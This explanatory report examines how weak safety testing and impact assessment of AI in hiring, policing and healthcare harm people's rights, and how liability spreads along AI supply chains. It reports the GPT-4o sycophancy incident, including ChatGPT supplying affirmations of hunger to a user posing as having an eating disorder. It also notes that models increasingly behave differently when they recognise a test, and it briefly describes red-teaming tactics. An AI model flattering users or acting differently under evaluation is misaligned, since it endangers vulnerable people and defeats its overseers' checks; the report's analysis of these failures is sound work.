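# Inadequate safety testing and impact assessment of AI: how rights are harmed and who is liable

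## The companies, the rights and the checks

Organisations that build or use an AI system can check it in two ways before it affects anyone. A safety test shows how the system behaves and how it fails. An impact assessment examines and records who a particular use could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. When organisations skip these checks or do them poorly, people can lose work, privacy, health or any practical way to complain. It is often unclear who is responsible for the loss, because several organisations usually stand between an AI model and the person it affects.

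*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by the Society of Human Resource Management, a professional body, that about one in four organisations use automation or AI in hiring. Suppose a woman applies to a retail chain to be a warehouse supervisor and is rejected within the hour. Nobody at the retailer read her résumé. The retailer subscribes to a screening service that scored her 58 out of 100, and the retailer's recruiters look only at candidates who score 60 or more. The service uses a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that can read and write ordinary language. The software firm that sells the service did not train the model. It pays an AI company for access and adds its own instructions and scoring scale.

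To find out why she scored 58, the applicant has to start with the retailer, which chose the job requirements and the cut-off. Its staff do not know how the score was produced and can only refer her to the software firm, which wrote the instructions and decided that the model should return a number. The firm's engineers cannot say why the model gave her résumé that particular score, so they would refer her to the AI company, where nobody knows about the warehouse job. The fault could lie with any of the three companies or with a combination of their choices, but 58 may also be a fair score.

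### The roles and their names

The AI company in this example is a model developer, which trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. The software firm is a service provider, which builds a usable system, often on someone else's model, and offers it under its own name. The retailer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The applicant is an affected person, meaning that the system has consequences for her life or rights whether or not she uses it herself.

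The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses different terms for the companies in this chain. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under their own name. The term therefore covers both the AI company and the software firm. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Article 3 also defines a narrower term, "downstream provider", for a company that builds a model into a system, even if the company made the model itself.

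English lawyers use different terms. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology business. *Liability for AI Harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written for the Taskforce by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a lawyer from the group of experts consulted on the statement, lists the parties involved: data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. "User" is the easiest of these terms to misread, because the drafters meant it to include businesses, according to Robolawyer (2026), a blog whose author raised the point at a consultation event in January. The retailer is therefore a user in the Taskforce's sense. "Deploy" is also ambiguous,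 because the January draft counted those who "test, deploy, operate" an application among its developers, while a passage of the final statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons refers to a "developer and/or deployer".

| Role | In the hiring example | AI Act | UK Jurisdiction Taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI company | Provider (of a general-purpose AI model) | Foundation model developer |
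| Service provider | Recruitment software firm | Provider (of an AI system), including a downstream provider | Application developer |
| Deployer | Retailer | Deployer | User, sometimes deployer |
| Affected person | Rejected applicant | Affected person | Affected third party |

One company can hold several of these roles. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), by BSR, a consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, gives the example of OpenAI, which trains the GPT models and also offers ChatGPT to the public. If OpenAI's own recruiters sifted applications with ChatGPT, the company would be model developer, service provider and deployer at once. A retailer that built its own screening tool on a rented model would be both service provider and deployer. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes between systems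 that an organisation builds in-house, systems that call another company's model over a paid connection, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for one customer.

A company's role also determines who supervises it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the AI Office in the European Commission alone supervises, with some exceptions, systems whose model and application come from the same corporate group. It also supervises deployers inside that group. National authorities still supervise all other deployers, including the retailer.

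### What each check can find out

Safety testing examines how an AI system behaves, while an impact assessment examines how a particular use of the system will affect particular people. A company can do either well and still know little about what the other covers.

The usual way to test a hiring tool for bias is to keep a résumé's qualifications the same, change something that should not matter, such as the name, and see whether the result changes. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) ran this test on four language models, using 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions. They built each résumé with a known pattern of required and preferred qualifications, and fifteen specialists checked that the hiring criteria made sense and that the stronger résumé in each pair was in fact stronger. The researchers found little or no bias in any of the four models when they swapped in names associated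 with different races and ethnic groups, or Indian surnames associated with protected castes.

Roy and colleagues also varied the kind of answer they asked for: a yes or no, a grade, a numerical score, a rating of each qualification, a choice between two candidates, or a ranked list. Scores generally reflected real differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. In head-to-head comparisons, the order in which the model received two résumés significantly altered which one it picked. The researchers conclude that readiness for use is a property of the whole configured system, meaning the model together with its instructions, answer format and screening rules. If they are right, the AI company cannot do the software firm's testing for it, because the software firm makes several of the choices that determine the outcome.

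Test results also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports on fourteen models acting as recruiters, with more than 24,000 paired postings for each. The applications in each pair differed in the race suggested by the applicant's name, and the researchers compared callback rates. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no gap or a statistically significant gap of between 0.37 and 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. OpenAI's models favoured White applicants by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no gap in 2026. If a software firm tested its service in 2023 and later switched to a newer model, the test would not have covered the version it now sells.

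The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since they used different models and methods, and 210 résumés may be too few to detect gaps of a point or less. But they make it hard to generalize a finding of "no bias" from one setting to another. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared audits of model decisions in hiring, lending and triage, and concluded that the way an auditor sets up the test can matter about as much as the bias the auditor is looking for.

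Suppose the screening service passes every test of this kind, but the retailer has told it to mark down anyone without five years of unbroken employment. The service applies that rule regardless of the applicant's name, so swapping names reveals nothing. Yet the deployer's instruction still disadvantages people who stopped work to raise children or recover from an illness. EU legislators acknowledged in the preamble to the 2026 amendments that deployers' actions can also cause bias. They extended a limited permission to deployers of high-risk systems (those under the Act's strictest duties short of a ban) to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to look for bias.

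The retailer ought to catch this in an impact assessment. Assessors have to ask who applies for these jobs, which of them the rule will exclude, whether a recruiter ever reads the low-scoring résumés, whether applicants know that software scored them, and how a rejected applicant can get the decision reviewed. BSR grades the severity of a harm by how many people it affects, how serious it is for each of them, and how far a remedy could restore them to their previous position. If the retailer gets 20,000 applications a year and the service wrongly rejects one in a hundred, 200 people lose a fair chance at a job. BSR also expects assessors to consult the people affected, or at least organisations that can speak for them.

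A thorough assessment does not make up for a missing test either. The retailer might decide that a recruiter will review every rejection and that every applicant may appeal, and still not know that its service favours whichever résumé comes first. The recruiter may not correct this bias. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

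The difficulty for the chain as a whole is that knowledge and skill are split between companies. Developers training a general-purpose model do not yet know most of the ways others will use it. BSR adds that blanket restrictions at this stage can interfere with legitimate uses, since content that is harmful in one setting may be acceptable in another. Deployers know their own setting best, but many are small and lack the expertise to examine or repair a model. Brown points out that deployers also need information from companies further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report problems to whoever can fix them.

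### How human rights reach a private company

The rights most at stake are equality, privacy, life and bodily integrity, and an effective remedy. The applicant's case is mainly about equality, but privacy law also governs what the companies do with her résumé, because it is personal information. Medical uses can put life and bodily integrity at risk. Brown describes a tool that examines lung X-rays for signs of cancer and also contains a voice recognition model from a second company. If the tool missed a tumour, the patient could die. To get a remedy, a person must know that something went wrong and whom to hold to account, and the applicant knows neither. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), expressed particular concern about equality, privacy and remedy.

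Human rights treaties, however, bind states and affect companies only indirectly. The applicant cannot take the retailer to the European Court of Human Rights, and in that strict sense a private company does not violate the European Convention.

Parliaments turn rights into duties for private bodies mainly through statutes: discrimination law gives effect to equality, data protection law to privacy, and product safety law to life and bodily integrity. The UK's Equality Act 2010, for instance, forbids private employers to discriminate in hiring. The EU's AI Act explicitly links its rules to fundamental rights by defining a "serious incident" to include breaches of EU obligations intended to protect those rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to health. If an AI screening service led an employer to break discrimination law, that could therefore count as a serious incident.

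Ordinary civil claims protect many of the same interests, usually without mentioning rights. For example, a patient injured by a careless diagnosis can sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found that English law can largely handle AI harm without a special regime. However, its statement did not cover data protection or the use of AI by public authorities.

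States must also protect people from one another. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, says states have a duty to guard against abuses by businesses and to provide remedies for them. If the law did not protect the applicant from a discriminatory screening service, she might have a complaint against the state. Unlike the retailer, a British police force is a public body and must itself respect Convention rights under the Human Rights Act 1998, so a person whom the police wrongly identify with face recognition can rely on those rights directly.

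Companies also have a responsibility that no court enforces directly. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and answering for its effects on people's rights. According to BSR, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should help put it right, while a company merely linked to the harm through its products or business relationships has no such responsibility but should consider using any influence it has.

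A retailer that turned people away because of their ethnicity would have caused the harm, and a software firm whose scores steered it towards doing so would probably have contributed. The AI company is harder to classify, because it could plausibly say that it was only linked to the harm. If so, the Principles do not require it to offer the applicant anything. The Council of Europe observes that no general guidance yet exists on how corporate responsibility for human rights applies to AI.

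### When a missing check matters

Failing to test an AI system is not always unlawful in itself. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, so an employer there that skips the audit breaks the law even if its tool treats everyone alike. No English statute specifically requires a bias audit of hiring software, although data protection law may require an employer to assess the impact of using it. In negligence, as Whittaker explains, a claimant has to show a duty of care, conduct below the required standard, and foreseeable harm as a result. Poor testing can help prove that the conduct fell below the standard, but the claimant must still prove the duty and the harm.

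A missing test does not always hurt someone. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found no racial gap in OpenAI's 2026 model, so a retailer that adopted it without any testing would have taken a risk with its applicants but, on that one measure, would not have harmed them. To trace her rejection to a missing test, the woman who scored 58 would have to show that a proper test would have caught a fault in the scoring and that she would have reached 60 without the fault.

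## How a missing check becomes harm to a person

A check is meant to catch a fault before it reaches someone like the rejected applicant. It can fail in five ways: nobody runs it; it measures the wrong thing, or tests the wrong people or setting; someone sees a bad result and goes ahead anyway; the result never reaches the next company; or the system or its use changes after the check.

### No test at all

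Suppose a care home buys software that sorts residents' night alarms by urgency, so that two staff can cover forty rooms. The supplier has never tested it on recordings of people who have fallen. A woman with a broken hip calls out quietly, the software ranks her call near the bottom of the list, and she lies on the floor until morning. The missing test endangered her life and bodily integrity, and an afternoon of testing with recorded alarms might have exposed the problem.

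In the UK, a product like this usually needs no approval before its first use. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in oral evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that most UK regimes assess after release whether a company has complied with the law. Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, contrasted this with medicines. Narayan named one exception, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decisions. He added that the government's AI Security Institute assesses models before release, but it does so with large model developers and would probably never assess alarm software from a small supplier.

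Commercial pressure also discourages testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while people outside the company bear many of the harms caused by inadequate testing.

Even a legal duty to test may achieve little. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites research in which only 5% of employers had posted the bias audits that New York City requires. Employers have discretion over whether their tools fall under the law, so the other 95% did not necessarily break it. But an applicant cannot tell an exempt employer from one that skipped the audit.

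### The wrong test

A health service offers patients a chatbot that advises them whether to go to hospital. The provider tested it on exam questions written by doctors, and it answered nearly all of them correctly. But patients write to it late at night, some in a second language, and leave out the symptom that matters. One patient with chest pain follows its advice and stays at home. The provider put his life at risk by testing the chatbot's medical knowledge instead of how well it advises patients. If the chatbot fails mostly people from one ethnic group, it also threatens their right to equality.

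Bengio and colleagues describe research on language models tuned to sound warm. These models made errors, including unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, yet scored about as well on standard tests. In a separate medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real use.

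A realistic test can still be too small. Suppose the provider runs 3,000 realistic conversations and sees no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a run is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials. The provider can therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.1% at 95% confidence, but a million conversations could still include anywhere from zero to about 1,000 dangerous answers.

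*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule of three, a statistical method for estimating how high a failure rate could still be when a test finds no failures, to AI safety tests. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. Small tests are therefore quite good at ruling out common failures but nearly useless for ruling out rare ones, even when a rare failure could kill someone.

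The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but testers often write many prompts from one template. Suppose the provider's 3,000 conversations came in families of 25 similar questions, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same family. By the approximate standard correction that Kaur uses, the 3,000 conversations would give about as much information as 880 independent trials. The limit would rise to roughly 0.34%, or 3,400 dangerous answers in a million. Even that limit would apply only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur shows that without a reason to think use resembles the test, a clean result sets no upper limit on failures in use.

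An average can also hide who bears the errors. Imagine that the provider runs 10,000 trials and has promised an error rate below 0.5%:

| Patients | Trials | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 19 | 0.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 29 | 0.29% |

The chatbot easily passes the test, even though members of the minority group encounter errors ten times as often as everyone else. The smaller the group's share of the trials, the less its errors raise the overall error rate.

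*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real records. The researchers obtained about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on online games. US regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model, and its own researchers had published an analysis of selection rates, but that analysis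 pooled all the employers and so could not show disparities in the individual positions people applied for.

British police use face recognition software to compare images of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores each photograph for similarity and returns those that meet a set threshold as possible matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports test searches for people who were not in the test database, so any match was false. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches. At 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The rate for Black women comes from repeated photographs of only sixty women, so its exact size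 is uncertain, but the difference between Black men and Black women was statistically significant.

### A known fault, left in place

A bank tests software that freezes suspicious accounts and learns that it freezes the accounts of customers with foreign names three times as often as other accounts, although fraud is no more common among these customers. The managers switch it on anyway, because it is November and fraud peaks before Christmas. The test revealed the problem, but the managers' decision endangered the customers' right to equal treatment.

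Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. According to the council's documents, it also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

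The police also had to weigh the correct matches that a higher threshold can miss. In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced the share of searches that found the right person from nearly all to 91.9%, and those tests used better photographs than police often have. But the fall from 56% to 14% combines correct matches lost with false ones avoided, so it does not show how many useful leads the police gave up.

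The Home Office relies on people to catch the errors. Its *Summary* (2025) of the tests says that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must review every match, and that police treat a match as a lead, never as evidence. The Home Office had also bought a new algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between groups. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake.

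The human review was weaker than the Home Office had assumed. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some had acted without enough corroboration, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of Guardian coverage. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee raised unconfirmed allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after misidentifying them with face recognition, in one case after the laboratory's report.

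Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported the pause in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Findings that stay with one company

Suppose a model developer discovers that its model sometimes repeats names and addresses from documents it handled earlier in the same session. Engineers log the problem to fix in the next version, but a software firm that rents the model never hears about it. To save money, the firm processes many clients' letters in a single session. A charity for victims of domestic abuse uses the firm's service, and one woman's new address appears in a letter to someone else's former husband. This violates her privacy and may put her in danger.

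Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a deployer may not know about risks that arose earlier in the supply chain. A company may keep its findings to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality. It may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from several companies' choices combined and appear only in use. The first and third reasons apply in the charity's case: the developer did not disclose what it had found, and the model's habit would have done little damage if the firm had opened a new session for each client. Sharma and Molamohammadi give a hiring example of the third: a program that extracts information from résumés shows no bias until a firm connects it to a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off.

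Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers have trade secrets to protect, contracts can restrict what a company passes on, and Bengio and colleagues accept that publishing details can weaken a model's security. These reasons don't explain why public bodies would keep a known bias from their regulator. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), a deputy commissioner said the regulator had learned of the police software's bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to a Home Office answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page.

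### Changes after the test

A city council tests an assistant that drafts replies to tenants' complaints, with a housing officer approving each one. It works well. Six months later the supplier adds a feature that lets the assistant close complaints it classes as resolved, and a busy manager turns it on. A tenant with mould in her child's bedroom receives a polite message and no repair, and her complaint disappears from the officers' list. The council has endangered her right to an effective remedy with software that passed its test, because the test took place before the assistant could close complaints.

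Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that suppliers continuously update hiring software, retrain its algorithms and adjust its thresholds, while the rules are written for a fixed product that an auditor can inspect once a year. They found no guidance on whether a small change calls for a new assessment. Even a small change can have a large effect. The police tests used the same software and photographs at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, and changing the threshold alone introduced the false matches.

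AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and can act without approval, add another difficulty because a test before launch may not show how they will behave later. Reed and colleagues explain that an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions, even if nobody updates it, and warn that it may recruit other agents that its deployer has never examined.

### Why three checks may do the work of one

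A chain of three companies should be safer than one company alone if each runs its own check, because each can catch what the others missed. Suppose the model developer, the service provider and the deployer each run a check that catches 70% of faults. If the checks are independent, a fault gets through all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so 27 of 1,000 faults would reach the public. If the provider and deployer rely on the developer's check instead, 300 would reach the public.

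Separate checks do not necessarily catch more faults than one check alone. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats checks as independent only when there is evidence that they are. When the overlap between two checks is unknown, its worst case is that together they miss as many faults as the better one misses alone. By the same reasoning, three checks that each miss 30% of faults could together still miss 30%. Checks that share only some blind spots can also let many faults through. Suppose three companies each run a check, none of them tests for a kind of fault that makes up a fifth of the total, and each independently catches seven-eighths of the rest. Each check still catches 70% of all faults, but about 20% get through all three.

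The main obstacle to independence is that developers know the model and deployers know its uses, but nobody knows both. Service providers work between the two, adapting the model to the settings where harm occurs, but Reed and colleagues point out that they are often smaller and less technically skilled than developers.

To help developers anticipate how AI will be used, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, recommend a "what-if" analysis that moves from broad uses to specific ones. Law enforcement, for example, divides into face recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence, which affect people's rights in different ways. They acknowledge that a general-purpose model has far more such scenarios than a system built for one job. Its developer can examine some of them and will leave the rest to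 its customers.

The customers, however, cannot repeat the developer's work. The retailer in the hiring example has no access to the model's training data or failure records, so it has to take the supplier's word about them. Many faults are effectively checked only once, because a defect in the model may be visible only to the developer and a harmful cut-off only to the retailer. For those faults the relevant figure is 30%, however many companies are in the chain.

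Misplaced confidence makes this worse. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on language models in emergencies, describes how easily an engineer can assume that a product from a company such as Microsoft or Meta works. The firm that resells the product may not understand it technically either, so each company can sincerely believe that another has tested it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second AI model used to check the first may miss its errors. A second check adds most when it uses something the first company never had. For example, the retailer could have recruiters read a random sample of low-scoring résumés from its own applicants.

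### One fault, many people, few complaints

A fault in an AI model can harm more people than a prejudiced recruiter can, because it can reach the customers of every company that builds on the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to trace business links around 36 major model providers and identified about 9,700 organisations. Not all of them use the providers' models, since the links include investment and regulation. The map also omits private deals. Still, it shows how much depends on a few companies near the top of the supply chain, whose choices affect everyone downstream.

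Using pymetrics records, Bommasani and colleagues estimate that another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward if the positions with racial gaps had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant turned down by one would get the same score from the others. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

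Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to shared software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that human decision-makers also make correlated errors, because they share a culture, biases and information. Bommasani and colleagues in effect reply with data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because it gave employers little reason to reject the same people. Real applicants differ, and separate employers might reasonably turn down the same weak candidate. However, the simulation found no applicant whom every pymetrics model rejected, so few of the people rejected everywhere they applied can have been unsuitable for every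 job.

Most of the people harmed would never have known about the fault. Some applicants do not realise that software screens them, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi, and those who do cannot see how it scores them. A person whose custody photograph appears in a list of possible suspects would probably not hear about it unless an officer contacted them. Even someone who suspects a fault sees only her own result, and a rejection looks the same whether the error rate for her group is 0.2% or 2%. The difference appears only in records of many cases, which the companies hold and which may be incomplete. About 60% of pymetrics applicants, for example, had no race on file.

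Companies therefore receive few complaints about such faults and may conclude that the system works. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence of this than a test that finds no faults, because a tester looks at every answer.

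## What model developers test before release

The developer is the first company that can examine a model's answers. After training a model and before selling access to it, large developers measure what it can do, try to make it misbehave, look for bias and for harm to vulnerable users, let outsiders examine it, decide whether to release it, and publish a report. These steps overlap. A fault that affects someone's rights can go undetected through all of them, often because the developer designed each check to find something else.

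### Measuring what the model can do

Engineers usually begin with capability tests. They give the model tasks with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and count how many it gets right. OpenAI treats these scores as a stand-in for how useful the model will be to its users, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

At this step, a rights-related fault would look like uneven performance. Suppose a model answers medical questions almost perfectly in English but gets one in ten wrong in Somali. As with the health chatbot, a good average could hide this, so the developer would need enough Somali questions to score them separately. Fluent speakers with medical knowledge would have to write those questions, so it is cheaper to test only the languages already covered.

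Even a thorough capability test measures only the model's answers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper that argues for independent certification, criticises evaluators for almost always measuring outputs but almost never the outcomes that follow. The AI company in the hiring example could measure how accurately its model summarises résumés without anyone counting who gets an interview.

### Trying to make it misbehave

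In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make the model do something it should not. They might pose as fraudsters or hide a forbidden request inside a harmless one. Skilled testers can find faults nobody had thought of, but they work slowly, so developers also use other models to write attacks and grade the replies.

Both methods would miss some privacy faults. Testers would probably catch a model that gives a stalker someone's home address. They would be less likely to catch one that mentions a colleague's illness while drafting a job reference, because nobody in that conversation is attacking the model. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The hiring example has no malicious user, as the retailer and the software firm may both want a fair score.

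Developers have good reason to concentrate on catastrophic misuse, since one successful attack could kill many people. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But testers have limited time, and testing for catastrophic misuse leaves less of it for smaller, more common faults. Bengio and colleagues made a similar choice. Their 2025 report covered bias and privacy, while the 2026 edition leaves those subjects to other assessments and concentrates on risks from the most capable models.

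### Looking for bias and harm to vulnerable users

A developer can test for bias by swapping names, as the hiring researchers did, but it does not know which jobs, countries or groups its customers will deal with. If it chooses 5 languages, 12 groups and 20 tasks, it has 1,200 combinations to test. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% in each takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 3.6 million in total. Software can run that many, but people still have to write realistic cases and check the grading. A developer that tested only a few American groups and tasks in English could approve a model that scores Roma applicants in Slovakia lower.

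The simplest test of how a model treats vulnerable users grades its reply to a single worrying message, so it can miss problems that develop gradually. If a user writes that she has stopped eating and the model suggests seeing a doctor, the model passes. The same model might agree with her slightly more each evening for three weeks without giving any single reply that a grader would fail.

Longer conversations carry more risk even if the model's behavior doesn't drift. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 replies has a chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of containing at least one harmful reply. A single-message test would measure only the 0.1% rate. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents blame their teenager's suicide on months of conversation with ChatGPT.

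### Letting outsiders look

Some developers give outside evaluators access before release. In the UK, the main evaluator is the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas AISI tested over two years: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. Discrimination and privacy are not on that list. A disability charity might quickly notice that a model writes less enthusiastic references for people who mention epilepsy, but cyber security specialists would have no reason to check for this.

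Developers also decide whether to submit their models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic, one of the largest developers, had for the first time released a model without AISI testing it. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November.

Commercial pressure to release quickly limits both internal and external testers. Short tests are most likely to miss bias in rarer languages and harm that occurs over several weeks of conversation, because the first takes many test cases to find and the second takes a long time.

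### The decision to release: GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The withdrawal is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account of what its checks had missed.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding the responses that score best on a set of signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but the company believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

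| Check before launch | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on stored questions | Generally good | They were too narrow to catch sycophancy, and none specifically tracked it |
| Hands-on trials by staff experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | They were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No block on the launch | They dealt mostly with malicious users and known high-stakes topics |
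| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Ratings could not distinguish a helpful answer from a flattering one |

Managers then had to weigh good numbers against the unease of a few experts, and they launched the update. OpenAI now says this was the wrong decision. The managers could have held the update for a week and asked the experts to find out what was bothering them. Cancelling it would have been harder to justify, because a feeling that something is slightly off is weak evidence, and a company that cancelled every launch on such grounds would release very little.

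The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour and changed its standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. That reply could have endangered the health or life of a user who really was ill.

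OpenAI's first explanation, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy, to let personality and reliability problems block a launch even when the evidence is hard to quantify, and to announce even subtle changes. It also conceded that tests will not catch every problem and that real use helps it find the rest. If so, some users will encounter faults before the company knows about them, and the extent of the harm will depend on how quickly it notices.

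### What developers publish

Most large developers describe their tests of a major model in a public report called a system card. The order of subjects gives some idea of the developers' priorities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, covers biological threats, autonomy and cyberattacks before general safeguards and harmlessness. A system card can also leave out a rights-related fault that the developer has found. If the developer published only an average score, the software firm in the hiring example could read the whole report and still not learn that the model does worse with résumés from one group.

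Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A framework sets out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and the count doesn't measure how well the companies test their models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, scored companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight companies on their safety practices, and no company got more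 than a C+.

Neither index tests the models, so the amount a company publishes doesn't show whether its model is biased. But Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing makes it hard to verify a developer's safety claims and to establish who is liable when someone is harmed.

### Models that recognise a test

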